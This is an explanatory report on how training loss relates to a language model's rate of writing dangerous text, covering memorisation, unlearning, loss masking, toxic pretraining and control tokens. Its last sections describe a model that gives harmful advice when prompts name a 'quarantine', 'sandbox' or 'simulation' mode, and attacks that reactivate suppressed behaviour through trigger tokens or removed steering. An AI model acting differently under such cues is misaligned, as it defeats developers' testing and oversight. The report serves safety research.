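# Whether Lowering Training Loss on Dangerous Text Reduces a Model's Generation of It, and How to Test It

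## What "lowering the loss on dangerous text" can mean

A language model assigns a probability to everything that could come next in a text. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters until it gives high probability to the text in a large collection. They track its progress with the loss, a number that is low when the model predicts the text well. Large collections contain text that developers don't want the finished model to write, such as instructions for making a weapon, abuse, a private person's medical history, or whole chapters of a copyrighted novel. In this report, "dangerous text" means all such text, whether the danger is physical, social or legal.

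Whether lowering the loss on dangerous text makes a model write less of it depends on which loss the developer lowered, because "the loss on dangerous text" can refer to at least three quantities. Lowering the ordinary loss tends to make the model write more dangerous text, while lowering either of the other two tends to make it write less, at least of the exact wording. In each case, someone still has to check what the model writes, because the loss alone doesn't establish how much dangerous text it produces.

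### Loss, perplexity and the true preceding tokens

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on all the tokens before it. The loss on a fixed text is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, in nats (units of the natural logarithm) per token:

loss = −(1/n) × [ln P(token 1) + ln P(token 2 | token 1) + … + ln P(token n | all earlier tokens)]

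Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss is their mean, 1.46 nats. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Here it is 4.3, so the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens. Doubling the perplexity adds 0.69 nats to the loss.

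Perplexity is usually computed on a fixed text that somebody else wrote. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) applies the same formula to answers the model has just generated, where a low value means only that the model assigned high probability to its own words. It does not show how well the model predicts a dangerous document.

The loss on a fixed text measures how well a model predicts each token given the true tokens before it, a setup called teacher forcing. During generation, the model instead continues from what it has written so far. It can therefore assign a high probability to the fortieth token of a recipe, given the first thirty-nine, and still almost never generate the first token.

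Researchers disagree about how much this mismatch matters in general. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how one early mistake in generation can lead to a series of others. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) points out that the true-token context follows directly from maximising the probability of the training text, so a developer who cares only about that probability has no reason to train on anything else. The damage to fluency may also be smaller than people once feared. In an experiment in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), a model received 100-token openings from real text, its own output, real text with the words shuffled, or random tokens. It continued even the shuffled openings fairly well. With dangerous text, though, fluency matters less than whether the model starts writing it at all, and the average loss over text that someone else has already written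 is a poor guide to that.

### From probabilities to an answer

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible token, and a separate decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so each prompt has one fixed answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which developers usually adjust first. Temperature divides the model's raw scores by a number T before they are converted to probabilities; a T below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method as nucleus sampling.

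At one position, a model might have only three possible tokens, with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the third token might begin a dangerous answer.

| Decoding rule | First token | Second token | Third token (dangerous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, T = 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 88.3% | 11.3% | 0.45% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.9 | 73.7% | 26.3% | 0% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

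Every row uses the same model, so the loss on any given text is also the same. Only the decoding rule differs, and depending on the rule, the model generates the dangerous token once in twenty draws, once in about 220, or never.

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from models that had gone through unlearning, which is further training that aims to remove the influence of chosen data. The models were asked about a news story on a Polish bus route whose number was to change from 666 to 669. Under greedy decoding, one of them replied with a line of religious praise, but one of its 64 sampled answers, at a temperature of only 0.2, gave the number as 669. This doesn't prove that the model remembered the story, because a model that had never trained on it also gave 669 in its worst answer out of 64. It does show how little the greedy answer reveals about the rest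 of the distribution.

### Three quantities that can fall

(a) *The ordinary loss on the text.* The developer trains the model on dangerous text, and the model gets better at predicting it. Lowering this loss should make the model less safe, because the training rewards the tokens that the developer does not want. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, further training on toxic web text, then had it continue harmless half-sentences, 25 times each. The extra training raised the chance of at least one toxic continuation in the 25 from 0.48 to 0.77. A developer may still want a low loss here, because a model trained on a lot of abuse is better at recognising it.

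(b) *A forget objective.* The developer wants to remove something the model has already learned. They pick a forget set, the examples whose content the model should stop producing, and normally also a retain set, examples on which the model should behave as before. Training then minimises a new quantity, the forget objective. In the simplest version, gradient ascent, this is the ordinary loss on the forget set with its sign reversed, so the ordinary loss rises as the objective falls. The curve in the training log slopes downwards, as in (a), even though the model is getting worse at predicting the text.

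A model can assign a text low probability and still express its content. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU, a benchmark built on invented authors. The question was which language one of these authors usually writes in. Unlearning cut the model's average probability per token for the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06, which raised the loss from 0.02 to 2.8 nats. The model still replied that she mainly writes in English, the fact it should have forgotten. English is an easy guess, so the example illustrates the point but is weaker evidence that the model retained the knowledge. In another of the paper's cases, gradient ascent pushed every score to roughly zero, which appeared to be a complete success, but the model answered by repeating the word "always".

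The gap also appears in larger comparisons. One method in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) multiplied perplexity on the forget set by 11 for one model and by 24 for another, without changing how either model ranked the correct answers. Perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text rose by similar or larger factors, so the method had damaged the models' fluency without removing the targeted knowledge. The two measures do sometimes change together. When *PreUnlearn* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after gradient ascent, accuracy on questions about Wikipedia passages fell most, by 9.3 percentage points, where perplexity had risen most. This result comes from one model and one method, and *PreUnlearn* does not claim that it holds more widely.

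(c) *The weight of dangerous tokens in the training loss.* The ordinary training loss counts every token equally. A developer can instead set the weight of the dangerous tokens to zero, or below zero so that training pushes their probability down. This changes the reported loss before the model itself changes. For example, a passage with eight harmless tokens at 2 nats each and two dangerous tokens at 5 nats each has an average loss of 2.6 nats. Excluding the dangerous tokens lowers the average to 2.0.

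Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested this on TOFU, treating the authors' names as the dangerous tokens. The model still read the names during training, but they either had zero weight in the loss or carried a penalty that discouraged the model from giving them high probability. (The penalty pushes in the same direction as a negative multiple of the ordinary loss, but is not exactly that.) Names appeared in 34.3% of the model's replies after ordinary training on the full answers, 4.1% with zero weight, and 1.5% with the penalty.

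Giving names zero weight in the loss still reduced how often the model wrote them. The original model, with no training on TOFU, put a name in 57.5% of its replies, mostly by copying it from the question. Training only on the text around the names was enough to teach the model to write "she" instead. In this experiment, then, not rewarding names achieved most of the reduction that penalizing them did, and the training objective contained no loss on the names that could have shown this.

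### The generation rate

The question is about the generation rate, which is the share of sampled answers that contain dangerous text, for a stated set of prompts and a stated decoding rule. The definition includes the prompts and the rule because the rate could be almost anything without them, as the table of decoding rules shows. Measuring the rate also requires a judge, which is a classifier or another language model that labels each answer as dangerous or not.

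Published figures that look like generation rates often measure something else. In the experiment of Gehman and colleagues, the figure that rose from 0.48 to 0.77 is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, averaged over prompts. A model that wrote toxic text in only 3% of its answers to every prompt would score 0.53 on that measure. These numbers are also not comparable with the toxicity results of Wang and colleagues, who used prompts from the same collection but took a single greedy answer to each and reported the classifier's score. Both methods are legitimate. The first is closer to the situation of a user who keeps resampling until something toxic appears, while the second misses outputs that a user would see only by sampling.

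### What the experiments use in place of danger

Four test beds supply much of the evidence, and in most of them the text is not dangerous in any ordinary sense.

TOFU, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), is a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 question-answer pairs written by GPT-4. Researchers first train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictitious, the model can only have learned about them from this training. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning by refusal, still uses the benchmark. Maini, Feng and colleagues warned from the start that the perplexity of the correct answer is an incomplete measure, because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

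*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text from BBC news articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter novels. For the news, the forget and retain sets are different articles. For the novels, the retain set consists of pages from a fan encyclopaedia, so a model should lose the books' text while keeping general knowledge of their world. The tests include word-for-word continuation and questions about the content. *MUSE* also has a hold-out set of similar text that the model never trained on. Comparing the loss on this set with the loss on the forget set helps detect whether the forget-set loss has stayed too low, or whether unlearning has raised it so much that it reveals what the developer removed.

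WMDP is the benchmark closest to weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, 4,157 of them in one version of the dataset. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material, because publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would help an attacker. They take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to assist misuse, but they do not take a high score as proof that it could assist. Multiple-choice scores also don't measure whether a model writes dangerous text. A model can pick the wrong letter and still give the correct information in its explanation, so Reisizadeh and colleagues scored free-form answers to WMDP questions as well.

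RealToxicityPrompts is the exception because it measures the actual harm. It consists of 100,000 first halves of sentences from the web, about 22,000 of them already toxic, and a commercial classifier called Perspective scores what a model adds. But toxicity is a poor stand-in for weapon recipes, because it is a style of writing that can appear after almost any prompt, while a recipe is a specific set of facts that someone usually has to ask for. A method that stops a model from producing insults may do nothing to stop it from giving synthesis routes. It is also only a hypothesis that success with invented novelists carries over to real hazards, and that needs its own test.

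## How the loss on a text relates to the chance of writing it

The ordinary loss (here called "loss") on an exact text after an exact prompt determines the chance that a model writes that text after that prompt. Developers usually care about every wording of the dangerous content, after every prompt that a user might send. The loss on a fixed text can mislead them about this, because it can rise sharply while the model writes almost as much dangerous text as before, or barely change while dangerous output falls a hundredfold.

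### The chance of an exact copy

Because the loss L is an average over a text's T tokens, their negative log-probabilities add up to T × L. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability of the whole text:

P(text | prompt) = exp(−T × L)

A model that samples at temperature 1, without top-p or any other cut-off, draws each token from the same probabilities used to compute the loss. The chance that one sampled answer starts with exactly this text is therefore exp(−TL). Teacher forcing introduces no error here, because a model reproducing the text also conditions on the true preceding tokens at every step.

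If a model's loss on a 50-token passage (somewhat under 40 English words) is 0.1 nats per token, its chance of writing an exact copy is exp(−5), or about 1 in 150. At a loss of 0.5, the chance is exp(−25), or about 1 in 70 billion. Both losses would look low in a training log, since they correspond to perplexities of 1.1 and 1.6.

The chance of writing a text depends on its length as much as on its loss per token. At 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token text has a chance of about 1 in 5 × 10²¹. The practical effect of raising the loss also depends on where it starts. For a 50-token passage, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 nats per token turns text that a persistent user would see into text that nobody will. Raising it from 2 to 4 lowers the chance from about 1 in 10⁴³ to 1 in 10⁸⁷, which makes no practical difference.

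The formula applies to each text separately, so averaging the loss over a forget set first can give a badly wrong answer. If two 50-token passages have losses of 0.02 and 0.98, their mean is 0.5, which suggests a chance of 1 in 70 billion, but the model will reproduce the first passage in 37% of samples. Memorisation in real models is similarly uneven. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) computed the chance of exact 50-token continuations for passages from 200 books. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the wider book collection had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being reproduced. Yet the model had memorised nearly all of *1984*. About 43% of the first Harry Potter book was in continuations it would reproduce at least half the time, compared with 0.12% of the less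 famous novel *Sandman Slim*.

### How many samples it takes

If one sample reproduces a text with probability p, then n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, turned this into a measure of risk. To see the text at least once with probability q, a user needs

n ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

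samples, and the average wait for the first copy is 1/p. For a 50-token text under plain sampling, the two formulas together give these figures:

| Loss per token (nats) | Chance of an exact copy | Average samples until the first copy | Samples for a 95% chance of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 12 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 0.67% | 148 | 444 |
| 0.138 | 0.1% | 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.0045% | 22,000 | 66,000 |
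| 0.5 | 0.0000000014% | 72 billion | 216 billion |

A single pass through the model with the true text as input gives every token's probability, and therefore p, without drawing these samples. This works even when p is far too small for sampling to detect. Hayes and colleagues checked the calculation on 250 Wikipedia passages by drawing 1,000 samples for each from Pythia 6.9B, an open research model. The observed frequencies matched the predicted ones.

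The calculation must use the decoding rule that users will face. Both teams used top-k sampling with k = 40, which keeps the 40 most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Rescaling makes a text more likely than exp(−TL) if every token in it is among the top 40 at its step. A single token outside the top 40 makes the exact text impossible to generate, however low its average loss.

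Greedy decoding can miss a text that sampling would soon produce. Hayes and colleagues gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training passage. The model ranked the true token first at 49 of the next 50 positions and second at the other. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and never returned to the passage, so the standard test would count the passage as not memorised. Under top-k sampling, the model produced the exact passage with probability 16.2%. At that rate, it would take about six attempts on average to produce the passage, and 17 attempts would give a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

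The same thing happened across 10,000 Enron emails from the training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling could eventually produce 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding also made Pythia 1B look riskier than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B, even though GPT-Neo leaked more under sampling, at every number of samples. But greedy decoding can also overstate what a casual user would see. Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 samples per email before the share of emails with an even chance of appearing reached the greedy rate.

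With enough attempts a model might produce a passage by luck, so both teams ran controls on text the models had not trained on. Hayes and colleagues used emails from a spam collection. After 500,000 samples each, 0.3% of the unseen emails had a 90% chance of having appeared, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable only if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it, which requires an average (geometric mean) probability of 87% per token. In a book published after Llama 3.1's training, only the copyright notice and popular quotations came near that threshold. A very low loss on a long, distinctive passage is therefore good evidence that the model has memorised it.

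### Dangerous answers that the forget set does not list

For copyright or a leaked phone number, exact wording is much of the harm. For a weapon recipe it hardly matters, because any version with the right steps will do. The generation rate for a prompt is therefore a sum over every answer that the judge would label dangerous:

generation rate = sum of P(answer | prompt) over all dangerous answers

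The forget set might list one of these answers, or ten. The loss on the forget set depends only on the listed ones.

Even trivial variants of a passage can hold most of the probability that a model writes it in some form. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that a 50-token passage in a 32,000-token vocabulary has more than 10¹² versions that differ in at most two tokens. That is too many to add up, and plain sampling is slow. If a set of variants has a combined probability of 1%, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them, and reliably estimating a combined probability of 0.1% takes around 100,000. The team instead searched for the most probable continuations and added the exact probabilities of those within five token edits of the original.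 This gives a lower bound on the combined probability and takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples.

For one sentence of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14.3% chance of writing the exact text and at least a 71.6% chance of writing it with no more than five edits. In the larger Llama 2 70B, the search found 1,606 passages for which the exact text fell below the 0.1% threshold, but the total rose above it when near copies were included. A developer who tracked only the exact wording would have recorded these passages as safe. For 1,289 of them, the exact text had probability zero under top-k sampling, and in the most extreme case the near copies had a combined probability of 86%. Some of the edits were as small as a space after a dash.

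The problem applies to paraphrases as well as spellings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described it for multiple-choice tests, where "computer" and "PC" can both express the right answer but only one is listed. Since a model's probabilities must sum to 1, each wording takes probability from the other, and the listed wording's score understates the probability the model gives to the meaning. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this gap as the total probability of all synonymous wordings minus the probability of the listed one.

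That gap can grow during unlearning. In the following invented case, a prompt has one listed dangerous answer, some paraphrases of it, and some harmless answers. The last row gives the total loss on the listed answer, not divided by its length.

| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Listed dangerous answer | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| Its paraphrases | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Harmless answers | 0.05 | 0.099 |
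| Total dangerous share | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Loss on the listed answer (nats) | 0.5 | 6.9 |

The listed answer has become 600 times less likely, so anyone judging by its loss would conclude that the result was a great success. But the model still gives a dangerous answer nine times out of ten. The gap, here the combined probability of the paraphrases, has grown from 0.35 to 0.90.

The dangerous share would have been only slightly lower, at 0.875, even if the probability taken from the listed answer had gone to the other answers in proportion to what they already had. To lower it much further, training has to move probability specifically towards harmless answers, and an objective that only penalises one string doesn't reward that. Whether the paraphrases gain probability in practice depends on the method and the model, though researchers have measured such shifts in real unlearned models.

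### Less dangerous output with almost the same loss

Conversely, a model can assign high likelihood to real data and still rarely generate anything like it. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, make this argument for image models, crediting it to earlier work by van den Oord and Dambre. They imagine mixing an excellent model with one that produces white noise, so that 99% of the images are noise. The mixture still assigns every real image at least 1% of the probability that the excellent model gave it. Its log-likelihood therefore falls by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats per image, while competing models could differ by thousands of nats.

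With dangerous text, the mixture can be an improvement. Suppose that a developer changes a model so that, at the start of each answer, it follows its old distribution with probability 1% and otherwise follows a distribution that never produces dangerous text. For any dangerous text,

P_new(text) ≥ 0.01 × P_old(text)

so that −ln P_new(text) ≤ −ln P_old(text) + ln 100

Raising the total loss on a 500-token text by 4.6 nats makes the model about a hundredth as likely to write that text. The increase is only 0.0092 nats per token, so a loss of 2.00 becomes about 2.01, a change most people would take for noise.

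The argument shows what is possible, but no real training method produces exactly this mixture. It also depends on the text being long, because averaging over hundreds of tokens hides the change. On a five-token text, the same change would add 0.92 nats per token, which would be obvious. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) repeats the argument and responds by scoring generated samples one at a time, which is also how the generation rate is measured.

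Theis and colleagues also worked out that the mixture, when given part of the data, predicts the rest almost exactly as its 1% component would. In the text version, suppose the old distribution gives each true token a probability of 0.5 and the harmless one gives it 0.1. The odds in favour of the old distribution start at 1 to 99, and every true token multiplies them by five. The old distribution carries 56% of the weight in the next prediction after three tokens, and more than 99% after six. Nearly all of the 4.6 nats falls on those first six tokens, and from then on the model predicts the dangerous text about as well as before.

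### Refusals and the first few tokens

Safety training can have a similar effect. A model that used to open its answer with the first line of a recipe learns to open with an apology. If the probability of the recipe's first token falls from 0.9 to 0.009, the loss at that position rises by 4.6 nats. The loss at the other 499 positions can stay the same, because teacher forcing gives the model the true first token.

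*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) presents evidence that safety training at the time worked largely this way. It compared aligned models with their unaligned counterparts using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and found most of the difference in the first few tokens of the answer. Just making an unaligned model more likely to begin with a refusal brought its measured safety close to an aligned model's. The protection quickly failed when something led the model to begin its answer differently.

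Low loss on the later tokens indicates what the model could write if an attacker supplied the opening, but it is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary prompt produces the recipe. A developer can assess both risks by reporting the loss at each position rather than as one average.

Not all safety training stops at the opening. *SAVeR²* (2026), which describes a training method for models that reason before they answer, computes the divergence at each position k as

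KL(k) = average over prompts x and answers y of KL[ P_aligned(next token | x, y before k) ‖ P_base(next token | x, y before k) ]

After this training, the model's predictions diverged strongly from the base model's throughout answers to safety prompts, but only slightly on general prompts. This is a counterexample to the first-token pattern. However, the divergence measures only how much the predictions changed, not whether they changed towards harmless text. Checking that requires testing the answers themselves.

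### The prompt in the test and the prompt from the user

Every probability in this section depends on what comes before the text, so a loss can't be converted into a generation rate without knowing the context it was measured in. For example, the same 50 tokens might have a loss of 0.1 per token after a page of their source and 0.5 after a user's question. The chance of an exact copy would be about 1 in 150 after the source page and 1 in 70 billion after the question.

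Cooper and colleagues tested how the length of the preceding text affects extraction. They gave Llama 3.1 70B between 25 and 800 tokens of preceding text from *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book in its training data, and computed the chance that it would write the next 50 tokens. More of the book became extractable as the preceding text got longer, but the gains levelled off, and some long stretches stayed below the threshold for extraction at every length tested. However, the same model produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole first Harry Potter book under deterministic decoding when given only the book's first few words.

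Those tests used models that continue a document, but most users ask a chatbot a question. Unlearning creates the reverse mismatch. It typically raises the loss on an answer when the answer follows its question from the forget set, but the same content may remain easy to predict after a different question or in the middle of a document.

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) observed this in four small GPT-2 models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters. They trained the models on 10,000 biographies of invented people, which gave facts such as each person's birthday, university and employer. One group's biographies appeared ten times as often as the others. The models also trained on questions and answers about half of the people, and by the end they scored around 80% on questions about the rest. The team then made the models unlearn question-answer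 pairs about either the frequent group or a rare one, without using the biographies in the unlearning. Afterwards they asked the questions again, and also had each model continue a biography cut off just before the fact being tested. They scored both tests by how closely the output matched the right answer.

In the smallest model, unlearning people's employers pushed the question score below 20% for both the frequent and the rare group. On biography completion, the frequent group kept about 20 percentage points more than the rare one. The two scores differed most when the models were trained to answer "I don't know". Their biography completion never fell below 98%, so a user who learned nothing by asking a question could still get the fact by typing half a biography.

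The gap between the two scores, averaged over four attributes and three training runs, widened with model size. Larger models lost more of their ability to answer the questions but kept more of the biographies. This might mean that unlearning is harder in larger models, as Krishnan and colleagues conclude. But the gradient ascent runs used a lower learning rate and a heavier weight on preserving other knowledge for the two larger models than for the two smaller ones, and either choice could have protected the biographies. All four models are also tiny by current standards.

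A second experiment used OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, and real facts such as national capitals and book authors. The team compared the model's answers to reworded questions with its score on a true-or-false test, which showed the model a question with its correct answer and based the score on the probabilities of "True" and "False". For facts common in the training data, the answers either got worse by less than for rare facts, or got worse while the true-or-false score stayed above 99% of its original value.

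Krishnan and colleagues describe this as a model still giving high probability to sequences that it seems to have unlearned. Their tests support a narrower claim. Neither test computes the loss on the unlearned answer after its question, which gradient ascent is designed to raise. Biography completion tests generation from a different prompt, and the true-or-false test shows that the model can recognise a correct answer, which it may do without ever generating one. The facts are also harmless, and the median capital in the frequent group appeared near its country's name about 1.7 million times in the training data. A hazardous procedure found in only a few documents might be easier to remove, but the researchers did not test one.

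## Training on dangerous text with full, conditional, zero or negative weight

Two of the three meanings of "lowering the loss on dangerous text" are points on one scale. Under reading (a), the developer trains on dangerous text in the ordinary way. Under reading (c), they change how much its tokens count in the training loss. If w is the weight of a dangerous token, then

training loss = −(sum of ln P over harmless tokens) − w × (sum of ln P over dangerous tokens)

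where each P is the probability of the true token given everything before it. Ordinary training has w = 1. Masking the dangerous tokens sets w to 0, and penalising them makes w negative. A developer can also keep w at 1 but put a marker in front of the text that users' prompts won't contain, hoping that the model will write such text only after the marker.

A small calculation shows where each weight leads. Suppose that at some point in a sentence, 20% of the training texts continue with a dangerous token and 80% with a harmless one. A model that minimised the training loss perfectly would give the dangerous token the probability 0.2w / (0.2w + 0.8):

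| Weight w | Probability of the dangerous token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 0 | 0% |
| Below 0 | Approaches 0%, while the training loss falls without limit |

Even at zero weight, training makes the dangerous continuation less likely, because the harmless ones gain probability and all the probabilities sum to 1. This happens only where the training text offers a harmless alternative in a similar context. It also depends on good labels, because if a classifier misses one dangerous token in ten, the average weight on dangerous tokens is 0.1 instead of 0. Real models don't fit each position separately, so the calculation predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

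### Full weight and later safety training

Training on dangerous text at full weight makes a model generate more of it, as the toxic continuations from the retrained GPT-2 showed. Wang and colleagues found the same in OLMo 1B, a newer open model whose original training data had gone through a strict toxicity filter. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its training, replacing about 5% of them with Reddit documents that had failed that filter. The version trained on everything at full weight generated significantly more toxic text than any other version. Of the 212 million Reddit tokens, the classifier rated 97 million as not toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and 34 million as definitely toxic, so the definitely toxic sentences made up less than 1% of the 4 billion tokens.

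A developer might accept this if the toxic model were easier to make safe afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that it can be. They reason that when a model has seen little toxic text, its internal representation of toxicity overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity damages other abilities too. Training on more toxic data should separate these representations.

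To test this, the team trained models with OLMo 1B's design from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, and added posts from the forum 4chan until they made up between 0% and 25% of the data. The amount of clean text stayed the same throughout. They then tried to reduce toxicity with several methods, including an instruction in the prompt to be respectful, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and steering. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Steering shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from a direction associated with toxicity each time the model generates a token. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and are based on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups. The last two columns give the loss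 on ordinary web text, which rises when a treatment damages the model.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, clean | RTP, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
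| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the clean model, but after every treatment it is the less toxic of the two. The DPO result is the most convincing because toxicity on RTP fell to less than half the clean model's level at almost the same loss. Ordinary fine-tuning showed only a small benefit.

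The same steering strength damages the 4chan model more than the clean model, so it is fairer to compare them at equal loss. At a loss of about 2.85, the 4chan model is still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but the two are about level on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). Beyond 10% 4chan data, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the clean model.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts that a search algorithm had optimised to produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests to the clean model and 82% of those to the 4chan model. Strong steering cut these rates to 46% and 38.5%. Toxic pretraining therefore gave no protection by itself, and anyone who can switch off the steering can use the more toxic model without it.

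These were small models, and the dangerous text was a style of writing. The argument carries over poorly to weapon recipes, because a model can recognise a request for a synthesis without having seen the steps, whereas it needs examples of abuse to recognise abuse in its many forms.

### Text learned under a marker

Training at full weight under a marker aims to raise the probability of dangerous text after the marker and leave it low elsewhere. If a model can also write the marker itself, its generation rate on an ordinary prompt has two parts:

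rate = P(marker) × rate after the marker + P(no marker) × rate without it

Suppose a model writes dangerous text in 60% of answers after the marker and 1% of answers without it. If it produces the marker unprompted in 2% of answers, the overall rate is about 2.2%, more than double the rate without the marker. A developer can remove the increase caused by these unprompted markers by forbidding the marker token during generation. The rate without the marker depends on how much the training spilled over into prompts that have no marker, and the loss measured after the marker doesn't measure this spillover.

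Korbak, Shi and colleagues applied the idea to pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They used special tokens to mark training passages as desirable or undesirable, then conditioned generation on the token for desirable passages. Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed a related method the same year that labels toxicity in plain text, with either a numerical score or a description of the post as toxic or non-toxic. At test time, the prompt contains a score of zero or the non-toxic description.

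Li and colleagues compared both versions. On ToxiGen, toxicity fell from 41.4 in the clean, untreated model to 22.0 with numerical scores and 19.0 with descriptions. On RTP, it fell only slightly, from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1 respectively. The loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.60 to 2.71 and 2.73, and they suggest that inserting so many artificial strings distorts what the model learns about language.

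Wang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a model trained with control tokens still learns to write the dangerous text. Someone who downloads its weights can find the token that triggers this text, or manipulate the signals that suppress it.

Inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues published in 2025, uses an instruction in place of an arbitrary marker. During fine-tuning on data that contains bad behaviour, the developer uses a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) to tell the model to behave badly, then leaves that prompt out when the model goes into use. The usual explanation is that the instruction already makes the bad answers likely, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that irrelevant prompts don't work.

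In 2026, Dubiński and colleagues showed that the behaviour can return when a later prompt resembles the one used in training. A new token with no prior meaning might avoid such accidental matches, but it can't explain anything away until the model has learned what it means.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to teach it during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super base model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. The documents described AI systems that misbehave in a special quarantine mode, marked by a new token, and behave well outside it. After ordinary chat training, the team fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing harmful financial, medical and extreme-sports advice,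 under system prompts that placed the model in quarantine mode. They then tested the model without the token.

On 280 new questions about the same three subjects, the model gave harmful advice in 21% of its answers, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning prompts but no special documents. On six broader tests of misbehaviour, the averages were 17% and 41%. The model still picked up harmless features of the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German, so it had not ignored everything it learned in quarantine mode.

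The quarantine leaked, however. The team added a mention of a mode to the system prompt, using ordinary English words and never the special token:

| Mode named in the test prompt | Harmful advice | Broader misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on harmful advice, each of the same four prompts had given a rate of 0% or 2%, so the prompts elicited little or no harmful behavior until that training taught it to the model. When the prompt included the word "quarantine", the model was about as harmful as one never trained on the special documents. A developer who tested only the standard prompt would have reported a rate of 21%.

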